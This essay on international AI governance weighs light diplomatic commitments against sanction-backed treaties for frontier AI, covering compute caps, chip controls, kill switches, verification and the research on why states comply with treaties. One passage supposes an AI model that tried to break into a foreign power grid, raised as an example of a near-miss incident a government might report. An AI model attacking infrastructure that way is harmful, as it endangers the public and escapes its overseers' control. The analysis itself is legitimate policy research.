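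The last mechanism is tightening the duties at set intervals. The parties would start with duties that most of them can accept and reopen the text on a fixed date, so nobody has to win an argument for reopening it. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change has a similar cycle, in which countries submit new pledges every five years. Stauffacher proposes that the UN's scientific panel review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule, because the threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve.

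But the panel's current mandate doesn't allow it to prescribe policy, and choosing a threshold is a policy decision. The panel could publish the evidence, but the parties would have to adopt a new figure. If that required unanimity, one reluctant state could block every revision. Negotiators could avoid this by making a new figure apply unless a set number of parties object. They would have to write that rule into the original text, and a state that dislikes the prospect of tighter limits would recognize that the rule makes them easier to adopt.

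### The case for a floor

The most immediate advantage of a diplomatic floor is that states that disagree about regulation could still join it. At the Security Council meeting, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Both positions leave room for common test methods and a way to warn each other. More than twenty countries signed a more ambitious text that week, a Finnish and Norwegian declaration in favour of a global regulator under the UN, but the United States, China, India, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. ChannelNews cautioned that some of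 the five may simply have wanted to lead their own initiative.

A floor should also be quicker to negotiate. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, combined an expert survey with interviews and found that near-term cooperation looked most feasible on incident reporting, shared classifications of risk and capacity-building, which don't require states to reveal sensitive technical details or give others access to their computing power. This was a student research project based on expert opinion, and governments may not accept what the experts expect them to. Parts of a floor could start even earlier. Stauffacher wants states to agree on evaluation and reporting formats immediately, without waiting for the binding core.

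Legitimacy is a stronger argument for a diplomatic floor than it may seem from Washington or Brussels. Stauffacher cites a 2024 UN finding that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the major international AI governance initiatives, while only seven developed countries belonged to all of them. Governments that had no part in writing the rules have less reason to defend them. A floor leaves most decisions to each state, which fits the Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley's call at the Bridgetown AI safety summit in November for every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. But wide discretion doesn't guarantee an equal voice, and states with frontier developers would still know far more than the others.

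The argument that depends most directly on the absence of penalties is that governments may share more information without them. A government might learn that a model from one of its companies tried and failed to break into a foreign power grid, and that nobody abroad noticed. It might well report the attempt if it expected only awkward questions, because it would want the same warning from others. But if a report could bring tariffs or the loss of chip supplies, keeping quiet would be safer. Near misses like this are especially easy to hide, and other states could learn from them before anyone is hurt.

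This argument is plausible but has gaps. An agreement could punish concealment and promise not to punish incidents that a state reports promptly. States would then have more reason to report an incident than to hide it, provided that other states had a reasonable chance of discovering what was hidden. A floor also leaves domestic penalties in place, so a company might still hide an incident from its own government, which would have nothing to pass on. OpenAI eventually told Australia about the intrusion without any treaty requiring it to, but the warning came months late, which limited its usefulness.

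### The least willing state

If every party must consent to the text, the most reluctant one can limit it to commitments that party already meets. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* presents this as a strength. Its organisers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, and argue that even rivals have an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. On this view, a low bar is acceptable if it bans the worst outcomes, because that matters more than a long list of lesser duties.

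Some critics doubt that states can manage even that. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". How realistic an agreement is depends largely on what it would add to the Biological Weapons Convention, which already forbids its parties to develop these weapons. A ban on using AI to develop them would change little for those parties unless it also required governments to control how much help a model can give to private users. That requirement would bring back the cost and delay of testing.

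Despite their rivalry, Trump and Xi reached a narrow understanding on human control of major military operations, but neither has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An unambitious commitment is easier to correct later than a vague one. The parties can lower a compute threshold that is too high at a review meeting, but they can't measure compliance with a promise they never defined.

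Proponents also answer that states can add to the first text later. Bayer's optional protocols would let willing states go further without waiting for the rest. That would help with shared research or crisis planning, where a few states can benefit from working together, but it would do less to limit frontier development if the states with the leading developers declined to join.

### Competitors who ignore it

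A developer or government in a close race could sign a floor and then neglect it, or refuse to sign. Bayer partly concedes this, arguing that only international bodies that control a bottleneck can compel cooperation, as the International Monetary Fund does with loans and the World Trade Organization with trade sanctions. She therefore proposes creating a bottleneck through a central register of the interfaces that connect powerful AI models to other software. Operators that broke the agreed standards could lose their access. This would add a penalty to the floor, but for operators rather than states.

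Proponents of a lighter agreement can best reply that the main competitors already want some of what it contains. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get strategic rivals to negotiate. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* points to converging national rules: China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risks, Brazil and South Korea have passed laws, and the EU and India have issued guidance. In the United States, Congress and about a dozen state legislatures have debated thresholds and reporting rules.

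This evidence is weaker than it first appears. A debate in Congress may not lead to a law, and a published framework may have little influence on a company that is about to release a model. The selection effect is a problem here too, since people could credit a floor with rules that states were adopting anyway.

A floor would add most where a state cannot get the benefit by acting alone. No country can set up a warning channel by itself, and each one that joins makes the channel more useful to the others. A government also gives up little of its technological lead by sending a warning. It can lose much more by delaying a powerful model for further tests, so a competitor has a much stronger reason to ignore the duties on testing and prohibited development than the duty to notify.

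## What would sanction-backed rules for frontier AI contain, and what speaks for them?

Proposals with penalties concentrate on limits on training and duties to test, because competitors have the strongest reasons to ignore those rules. Such proposals also take more drafting than minimum commitments, since negotiators have to agree on a precise rule, what evidence triggers a response, who judges that evidence, what the penalty is, and how to treat states that never joined. Five published proposals differ greatly on these points, mainly because some would penalise a developer and others its government.

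### Five proposals

The mildest proposal is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield, Martin and Barten put forward in 2025. Developers who train above an agreed compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

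A pause works only if the developer's own government enforces it, so other states would need a way to pressure a government that refused.

The idea of using market access in AI agreements largely originates in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager and colleagues. They suggested that a new international organisation certify jurisdictions rather than companies, by checking whether each state's oversight of AI meets international standards. Other states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also stop selling specialised chips there. A state that never joined would be uncertified, so it would face the same treatment as a member that failed its review.

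A country therefore couldn't escape by leaving the agreement, but the import ban would be hard to apply. Once most companies use AI in design, accounting or customer service, nearly everything a country exports could involve uncertified AI. Customs officers would have to enforce the ban selectively or block most trade.

LaForge and Orr avoid this problem by applying the condition to the AI company itself. Under their plan, as summarised by PYMNTS, South Korea and South Africa could join the coalition alongside the larger markets named earlier. Members would also pool money for safety research institutes and share testing facilities. Without a way to test a model, the coalition would have no good grounds for excluding it. LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to agree on an agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and they hope the pressure will encourage the United States and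 China to adopt stronger safeguards.

Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, part of *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would enforce its rules by controlling access to chips rather than customers. An international AI agency would develop safeguards for frontier development and monitor whether each state's regulation meets them. The parties would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that comply. Non-compliant parties and states outside the agreement would lose access, and either could regain it by complying. Belfield's model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not meet the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He would introduce this penalty last, after the parties had set up a chip registry, checks on who holds each chip, and security features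 on the chips.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the harshest proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they expect it to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Their proposal includes fifteen draft articles and is much more specific than the others.

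The central rule is a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the computation behind some leading models of 2025. A developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Within 120 days, the parties would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a developer who used them in secret would need roughly two years to reach the banned level. Research into better training methods and more efficient chips would also have to stop. Otherwise the caps would soon lose their effect, because the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year.

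The draft makes a breach fairly easy to prove once somebody has found it. Any unauthorised development beyond the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the accuser doesn't have to show what the developer intended. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, then decides whether there was a violation. It can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A single party with credible evidence may also take protective action, which the council reviews afterwards.

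Non-parties would fare worst under this proposal. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them, and could use force against a non-party that tried to build superintelligence. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, remove or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Even then, it would still be subject to protective actions.

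| Proposal | Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Penalty | States outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audits above a compute threshold | Unacceptable risk | Network of AI safety institutes | Pause in development | A pause order does not bind them |
| Trager and colleagues | National oversight that meets international standards | No certificate | New international organisation | Import bans; possibly no specialised chips | Same as a member that fails |
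| LaForge and Orr | Testing before release and independent audits | A company does not meet the requirements | Governments in the coalition | Loss of the combined markets | Their companies must still pass |
| Belfield | Regulation that meets an agency's safeguards | No finding of compliance | Agency monitors; parties control exports | No large purchases of leading chips | Same as a non-compliant party |
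| MIRI draft | Caps on training, monitored chips, limits on research | Unauthorised activity beyond the limits | US–China council; any party in an emergency | More monitoring, sanctions, then force | No AI chips; force as a last resort |

### From a lost vote to military force

The lightest penalty a treaty body can impose is to suspend a member's vote, as the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did to Syria in 2021. Suspension does little beyond embarrassing the target, so it suits offences like a missed report. The MIRI draft doesn't include this penalty, and it would hardly work there because ordinary parties have no vote. The council may invite them to join its discussions, but only council members make the decisions.

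Withholding chips is a more serious sanction, but it takes effect slowly, because a state keeps the chips it already has and falls behind only as others buy newer ones. Belfield thinks it works because companies need every new generation of chips to compete, which makes stockpiling pointless. The measure is also narrow, since it would cover less than 1% of all high-end chips. Few governments would have to cooperate, because most advanced AI chips depend on factories run by the Taiwanese company TSMC, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines those factories need.

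The target will try to evade the restriction by smuggling or by building its own industry. In 2024, Belfield judged that states without a domestic supply chain were years or decades away from having one. A year later, the MIRI researchers described China's as already producing notable AI chips. Each use of this penalty gives other states a reason to make sure it won't work on them.

Cutting off cloud services and hosted models works much faster, because the supplier can refuse to serve the customer. In June 2026, a US order concerning foreign users quickly led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) uses that 18-day episode to argue for intermediate measures. Instead of an outright shutdown, a regime could limit the number of chips a customer rents or suspend its access to one dangerous capability.

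There is a safety argument for not cutting off cloud access. The MIRI draft would let non-parties keep renting chips in member countries, because inspectors could check that nobody was using them for banned training. A state that lost this access would have a stronger reason to build data centres that nobody inspects. The researchers mention a ban on renting chips as an option if the lighter restrictions fail.

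Closing a market hurts a developer in proportion to the sales it loses. The penalty could be heavy for a company with millions of paying customers abroad, but it would do nothing to a military laboratory. General trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans can also put pressure on a government that has no AI exports. But they harm exporters and travellers who have nothing to do with AI, as well as companies in the states that impose them.

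The last measure is force, for which the MIRI researchers cite two attacks on Iran's nuclear program. The Stuxnet cyberattack, which the United States and Israel reportedly carried out together, destroyed many Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the two countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so these cases offer little guidance on what would happen if the target were China or the United States. The draft would also move chips into a few declared sites, which would help inspectors but make an attack easier, and governments would surely notice that when deciding whether to join.

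Supporters of strong enforcement disagree about whether a treaty should mention force. The MIRI researchers think explicit terms strengthen deterrence and allow the parties to limit how force is used. Their draft bans annexation and regime change, requires the attacking state to announce what would make it stop, and commits other parties not to retaliate against a measured action. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Shapira asked Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, whether governments should have bombs ready for rogue data centres. Harris replied that "certain things don't have to be said". He may be right about the politics, since few leaders would want to defend such an article to a legislature, but leaving the threat unwritten also leaves it without agreed limits.

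### Why restraint might need penalties

States must give up a lot to comply with demanding rules. The MIRI researchers concede that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to foreign inspectors. A government that complied would bear these burdens immediately, while every other state, including any that cheated, would share the benefit. If the only penalty for cheating were criticism at an annual review meeting, a government might accept it in exchange for a lead in the most important technology of the period. It would have more reason to comply if cheating also meant losing access to chips or export markets.

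Penalties can also help states that have no wish to cheat. Il Foglio's *Le medie potenze possono salvare la governance dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, both Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said they would welcome slower development. Hassabis added that it would take international collaboration, and Amodei said that a binding agreement in which both sides slow down would be very hard to achieve. Suppose the United States and China would each prefer that both stop, but would rather race than stop alone. Each then needs a reason to expect the other to hold back. A penalty provides one by making cheating less attractive, even if nobody ever imposes it.

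This reasoning assumes that cheating would be detected. Harris said that the United States doesn't yet have the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more optimistic and think it possible to constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. They could both be right, because auditing a known developer is easier than ruling out a hidden one. Penalties would then provide more assurance about declared projects than about secret ones, which worry rivals most.

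Penalties could also hold back the newcomer in Finke's scenario. The MIRI researchers estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would probably last a couple of years before somebody else did. These are rough figures from people who want a global ban, but it seems right that a joint pause would last longer. Belfield also worries about "compute havens", states that would attract developers by regulating them lightly. Under a diplomatic floor, other states could invite a compute haven to talks, but withholding chips would make it a much less useful place to build a frontier model.

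Agreeing on penalties beforehand also saves time in an emergency. If governments discovered a banned training run that had two months left, they could spend those months arguing about whether to respond and who should pay. With a list of measures already agreed, they could act at once, and the offender would know what to expect. But a fixed response may not suit the actual breach, especially in a field where the rules could be out of date within a year or two. The MIRI draft therefore gives the council a choice of measures, which lets it adapt its response faster but makes that response harder to predict.

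### Can anyone sanction the United States or China?

The case for sanctions is most convincing when the target is a small or medium-sized state. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could absorb many penalties and block others. The MIRI draft has this problem because its council decides by consensus. If China suspected a secret training run in Nevada, it would need American consent for a challenge inspection, and apparently also for a finding that the United States had broken the agreement. The United States could also veto an appeal to the UN Security Council, another step in the draft.

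The proposal partly allows for this. Each of the two countries would run its own verification effort, with access to everything the agreement's technical staff collect, and either could act alone on credible evidence. So the coalition could discipline other states collectively, but its two leaders would have to enforce the rules against each other by themselves.

Economic pressure between the United States and China would be costly for both. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul estimates that complete separation from the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in lost sales over a decade. He also expects developing countries that rely on Chinese goods and investment to refuse to take sides. A limited sanction would cost much less than complete separation, and McFaul thinks China depends more on the world economy than the United States depends on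 China. The United States therefore has some room to apply pressure, but hardly enough to make China abandon a project its leaders considered vital.

Cutting off chip sales would normally be the most relevant penalty, but the United States already restricts them heavily, which leaves it less to threaten. It could relax its export controls in return for verified limits on training, and then threaten to restore them. Belfield similarly argues that his proposed agreement would benefit China because it would at least offer a path to buying advanced chips again. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, would first tighten the controls and act against smuggling, which he thinks would strengthen the American position in any later treaty talks. The United States could tighten controls now and offer to relax them later, but that offer will become less valuable as China's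 own chips improve.

Other countries have some leverage over the United States, mainly through the same supply chain. Forethought, a research organisation, describes a deal in which allied countries keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to frontier AI. Much later, if they feared that Washington would break its promise, they might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if it cut off their access. It is hard to picture an American president accepting this. It is technically possible today for Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to make the milder threat of slowing deliveries. But Belfield attributes these countries' cooperation on export controls partly to their alliances with the United States, and those alliances would also make them reluctant to threaten it.

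Middle powers without such a position have less leverage. In BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, an unnamed policy adviser predicted that nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister called for a pause, because Canada lacks the necessary chips. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition. Il Foglio is more confident that the middle powers' combined markets are large enough to enforce standards. But they would be closing those markets to something they need. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that these countries depend on AI controlled by American or Chinese companies and cannot match either country across the whole technology. If a coalition excluded the three best models, its own companies would have to use worse ones while their competitors elsewhere did not. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues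 that safety advocates in these countries should turn entirely from global governance to national interests.

That seems too strong for market access. A developer wouldn't lightly give up customers in the EU, India and Japan to avoid an audit that costs a small fraction of those sales. The threat of losing those markets is credible for cheap requirements like testing, but much less so for a long pause, which could cost a leading developer more than the foreign sales were worth.

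### Withdrawing restraint in return

Finke's assumption that a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation therefore looks reasonable for the usual kinds of sanctions. The best reason to doubt it is that each great power wants the other to restrain itself, so each can respond to a violation by dropping its own restraint. If China breaks a cap on training, the United States can stop observing the cap too, without a council's approval or a third country's help.

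Article 60 of the Vienna Convention already lets one side of a two-party treaty suspend or end it if the other commits a serious breach. In a larger treaty, any other party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. This condition fits a race between rivals well.

Whether the threat deters cheating depends on who is ahead and how soon the cheating is detected. Suppose American models are about seven months ahead of China's, as Finke estimates, and both countries stop at the same time and would otherwise advance at the same speed. If China trains in secret for two months before the United States notices and resumes, the American lead shrinks to five months. If the United States cheats for two months, its lead grows to nine, and China would not close the gap by resuming. The United States stays ahead in both cases, so China would probably want faster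 detection or some additional guarantee before it relied on this threat. But if China could hide a project for seven months, the United States would lose its whole lead before it could respond.

A more basic condition is that the cheating government must prefer mutual restraint to an open race. If it believes it would win the race, the threat that the other side will resume training won't deter it. In arms control, withdrawal has failed to restore compliance before. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations. Leaving freed the United States from a one-sided burden, but in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits.

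The threat to resume racing is also less believable the more dangerous the technology is. Two governments that mainly fear losing military or commercial ground can credibly promise to race if the other does. For governments that share the MIRI researchers' beliefs, resuming development would endanger their own populations as much as the cheat's. The researchers' draft is consistent with this, because it requires a state that withdraws to first give up the hardware it would need to race. That rules out the response a great power can make most easily, so the researchers have to rely on sabotage and force between nuclear-armed states. Finke's advice to allow withdrawal on four months' notice reflects a different priority, keeping the parties from being overtaken.

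Negotiators could also allow responses smaller than full withdrawal. If one side exceeded the cap by a factor of two, the other could double its own cap but go no higher. A side that refused an inspection could lose its own right to inspect. Such responses would leave most of the agreement in force and could deal with minor breaches, for which full withdrawal would be absurd. Each would still weaken safety a little, and parties that had done nothing wrong would share the added risk.

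Shared keys to AI infrastructure could stop a great power without racing or bombing it. The MIRI researchers suggest two forms: kill switches that American and Chinese officials install in each other's chip clusters, and locks on new chips that need regular approval from several countries. The parties could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. All three would give a rival power over a state that trade sanctions could not sway. But the rival could also use them to do great damage in an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan, so the American and Chinese militaries would probably object. Chip locks might be the easiest to accept if approvals took a long time to expire, since neither side could then use them for a surprise attack.

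Any of these arrangements would be hard to get through the US Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes. Democrats won 56 of the 100 seats in November 2026, according to Wiblin, so even a united party would need Republican votes. Harris considers a treaty a non-starter for this reason. He expects Trump and Xi to make a direct deal after an AI accident that kills people, and he and his brother want the United States to have its enforcement tools ready by then. Such a deal could rest on reciprocal restraint from the first day, but adding a standing council, inspection rights or duties for third countries in the same week would be much harder. A later president could also drop the deal without asking the Senate.

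## Do states breach agreements because they will not comply or because they cannot?

The choice between diplomatic minimum commitments and sanctions depends partly on why states break agreements. A penalty can persuade a government to comply if it could have done so and chose not to. A penalty does much less if the government had no inspectors to send, and losing a market may leave it with even less money to hire them. Scholars of international relations have argued about the causes of breaches since the early 1990s. The management school blames most breaches on problems that help and discussion can fix. The enforcement school thinks states keep most agreements without penalties because those agreements require so little of them.

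### The case for help and dialogue

Chayes and Chayes (1993) set out the management view in *On Compliance* and expanded it two years later in the book *The New Sovereignty*. They assume that states tend to keep their agreements. They find this plausible because officials have too little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty, so they normally follow a rule once it exists. Their government also consented to the rule, often after years of negotiation in which it could protect its interests. Chayes and Chayes don't claim to have proved the assumption and doubt that anyone could, since nobody knows how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

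If most governments mean to comply, most breaches must have causes other than unwillingness, and one is unclear wording. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, for example, banned import quotas. When American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese companies "volunteered" to limit their own exports. It is debatable whether this broke the agreement. More detailed wording doesn't always help, because a long list of forbidden acts suggests that anything not listed is allowed.

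States also breach agreements because they lack the capacity to comply. Any government, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But a government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% has to change what power companies and drivers do, which takes laws, detailed regulations, scientific judgement and money. Rich states can also fail to control what companies do. Suppliers in the United States and West Germany sold to Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, although both governments had export controls and presumably wanted them to work.

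Change also takes time, so a treaty judged at a single moment can look worse than it is. In 1985, the first parties to the convention on the ozone layer promised little more than to cooperate on research. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that destroy ozone, by 2000. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely by the same date.

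Chayes and Chayes treat these causes as possible legal defences. If a state pleads one in good faith and the other parties accept it, there has strictly speaking been no violation. To address the causes, they recommend better ways to settle disputes about what an agreement means, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing. In their view, sanctions are a poor substitute because they are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

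They also think a treaty can survive a fair number of breaches. Drivers on American highways average perhaps ten miles per hour over the limit, and the police mostly leave them alone. Parties should be stricter when national security is at stake, but even then they have sometimes been patient. The Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated its treaty with the United States on missile defences. The United States complained for years and linked the dispute to progress on later agreements, but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

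The management school can count this as a success for dialogue, although American pressure also contributed. Patience made sense because one radar did not threaten American security, whereas one unauthorised training run might if it produced a system that nobody could control. The parties to an AI agreement could therefore tolerate many late reports but very few breaches of its central prohibitions.

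### Why good compliance can mislead

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply and that few treaties rely on punishment, but reject the conclusion that punishment is unimportant. They compare the management school to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She hears about as many mistakes at concerts in her own district as in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

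States can also choose treaties that are easy to comply with. Downs and colleagues define the depth of a treaty as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If governments mostly sign shallow treaties, they will mostly comply, and their compliance record will provide little evidence of how they would behave under a deep one.

A prisoner's dilemma shows why depth matters. In this situation, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose two rival states agree to restrain their AI development, and each year is one round. In every round, a state gains from the other's restraint and loses from its own. If neither shows restraint, both score zero. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument.

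| Treaty | Benefit from the other's restraint | Cost of own restraint | Score if both comply | Score for cheating alone | Score for complying alone | Rounds of retaliation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Medium | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Deep | 20 | 15 | 5 | 20 | −15 | 4 |

A state that cheats alone saves the cost of its own restraint, so the gain from cheating is 1 under the shallow treaty and 15 under the deep one. The benefit of keeping the treaty grows much more slowly, from 2 to 5. Suppose the other state finds out after one round and responds by dropping its own restraint for a while. The cheat then loses what it would have scored from mutual compliance. Under the shallow treaty, a single round of retaliation costs it 2, which is more than it gained. Under the deep treaty, three rounds only cancel the gain, so deterrence takes four.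 (This ignores the fact that governments usually care less about later years, which would make longer retaliation less effective.)

If neither state believes the other would retaliate for more than one round, they would sign only the shallow treaty, and both would keep it. An observer would see perfect compliance with hardly any punishment and might recommend the same approach for every other agreement. But each state would be missing out on the 3 extra points per round that a deep treaty could have given it.

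The original article models tariffs that start at 100% on both sides. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the payoffs that Downs and colleagues assumed, so the pattern matters more than the exact limit.

The two schools can agree about the top row. Habit, legal obligation and the effort of recalculating could easily outweigh a gain of 1, and officials might comply without thinking about retaliation. The same factors are much less likely to outweigh a gain of 15.

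Some breaches are also hard to attribute to misunderstanding or a lack of money. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the early 1920s, the United States could convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two of its carriers weighed nearly 36,000. Japan broke the rules more systematically and often in secret. Both navies were able to measure the weight of their ships. In international fisheries, developed states that could have afforded to monitor their fleets often saw little reason to restrain their fishermen while other countries ignored the limits.

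These examples show that deliberate breaches happen, but not how common they are, because Downs and colleagues picked them as counterexamples. The article also concedes that the arms reductions at the end of the Cold War look deep and had no enforcement provisions, although it is hard to say how much the Soviet Union's successors would have cut anyway. It concedes too that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Governments can't easily produce such changes, but they can write a penalty into a treaty.

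A treaty without formal penalties may still succeed because states expect to be punished for breaching it. Dai cites Downs and colleagues' finding that some agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union worked this way, with each side expecting a response to any dramatic breach. Such cases support the enforcement school's account of why states comply, but they also suggest that negotiators don't always have to agree on the punishment beforehand.

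### What signing changed at the IMF

It is hard to measure what a treaty achieves because of the selection effect, in which a treaty gets credit for good behavior that would have happened without it. The most thorough dispute about this effect concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. A government that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports.

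In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that governments that had made this promise were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than those that had not. Her estimate controlled for economic conditions and other measurable influences. She attributed the difference to reputation. By signing, a government told investors that it would keep payments open, and it would lose credibility if it broke its word.

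von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reexamined the same data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. The raw difference is even larger than Simmons's estimate. Signatories had restrictions in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26%, compared with 1,326 of 1,746, or 76%, for non-signatories. But much of the improvement came before the promise. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions dropped sharply, from 70% to 31%. The IMF usually encouraged countries to sign only once they had removed most or all of their restrictions, so a signature often confirmed a change that had already happened.

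Simmons had controlled for influences she could measure. Von Stein also wanted to account for influences that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She estimated three equations together: one for which states sign, one for whether signatories restrict payments, and one for whether non-signatories do. Her method allows the unmeasured factors behind signing to be correlated with those behind later behaviour. For signatories, the correlation was about −0.5, so unmeasured factors that made a state more likely to sign also tended to make it less likely to restrict payments.

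By this estimate, selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the apparent effect of signing. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, the commitment still made new restrictions 13 percentage points less likely, but the effect virtually disappeared after that.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract states already inclined to comply and still restrain them later. A government that intends to comply may be tempted to stop when conditions change, and its promise then gives it a reason to continue. It may also bring its policies into line early because it plans to sign, in which case some of the improvement before signing is an effect of the treaty.

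They also found a technical fault in von Stein's model. One variable identified the years after a country had signed, so it predicted membership almost perfectly and made the model's estimates unreliable. When they removed the correction for selection but kept the rest of her model, the estimated effect rose only from 10 to 14 percentage points for countries that had restricted payments within the past year. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore came from other choices, such as how each handled the passage of time.

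Simmons and Hopkins then compared countries that signed with similar ones that did not, matching 42 to 47 signings with six-year periods from countries that had the same recent record of restrictions. They also looked for signs of political will in related policies, such as membership of the world trade system and openness to foreign capital. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, but the plausible range was 4 to 43. Matching also can't rule out that a difference nobody measured could explain the result.

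Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, revisited the question with a method that allows for unmeasured influences but makes weaker assumptions about their statistical form. They found evidence both that states already inclined to comply were more likely to join and that joining restrained states' later behavior. The restraining effect was smaller than Simmons reported, but it lasted much longer.

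So signing probably did change behaviour somewhat, even though the IMF offered no direct reward for it. That is encouraging for diplomatic minimum commitments, but the same mechanism may not work for all of them. Traders and banks notice quickly when a government blocks payments, and investors can respond. Few outsiders would notice a secret training run, and investors who learned of it might welcome it. Reputation is more likely to support public commitments, such as publishing test results, than a cap that a government could break in secret.

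Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. The Washington Monthly reports that states that join human rights treaties are more likely to commit abuses than states that do not. This is probably because of which states choose to join, according to research by Yonatan Lupu that the magazine describes. An AI agreement could likewise look worse than it was if the countries with the most dangerous AI projects signed first.

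Von Stein also suggests that the IMF's screening was useful in itself, because becoming a signatory took enough effort to discourage governments that did not mean to comply. An AI agreement could similarly require states to pass a testing law before joining, which would make membership better evidence that a state intends to comply. But this would also keep out any state that refused, and those states might include the ones whose developers worried other members.

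### Obligations that states could not carry out

The Montreal Protocol is a clear case of inability. Parties had to report their yearly consumption of CFCs, but four years after the signing only about half had done so in full. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that lacked the knowledge and technical skill to collect the data. As Chayes and Chayes describe, the parties and the secretariat worked hard to fix this, with some success. The Protocol was also the first treaty whose parties promised substantial money to help developing countries meet the extra costs of compliance.

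This was a duty to count and report chemicals, which is probably easier than supervising a large data centre.

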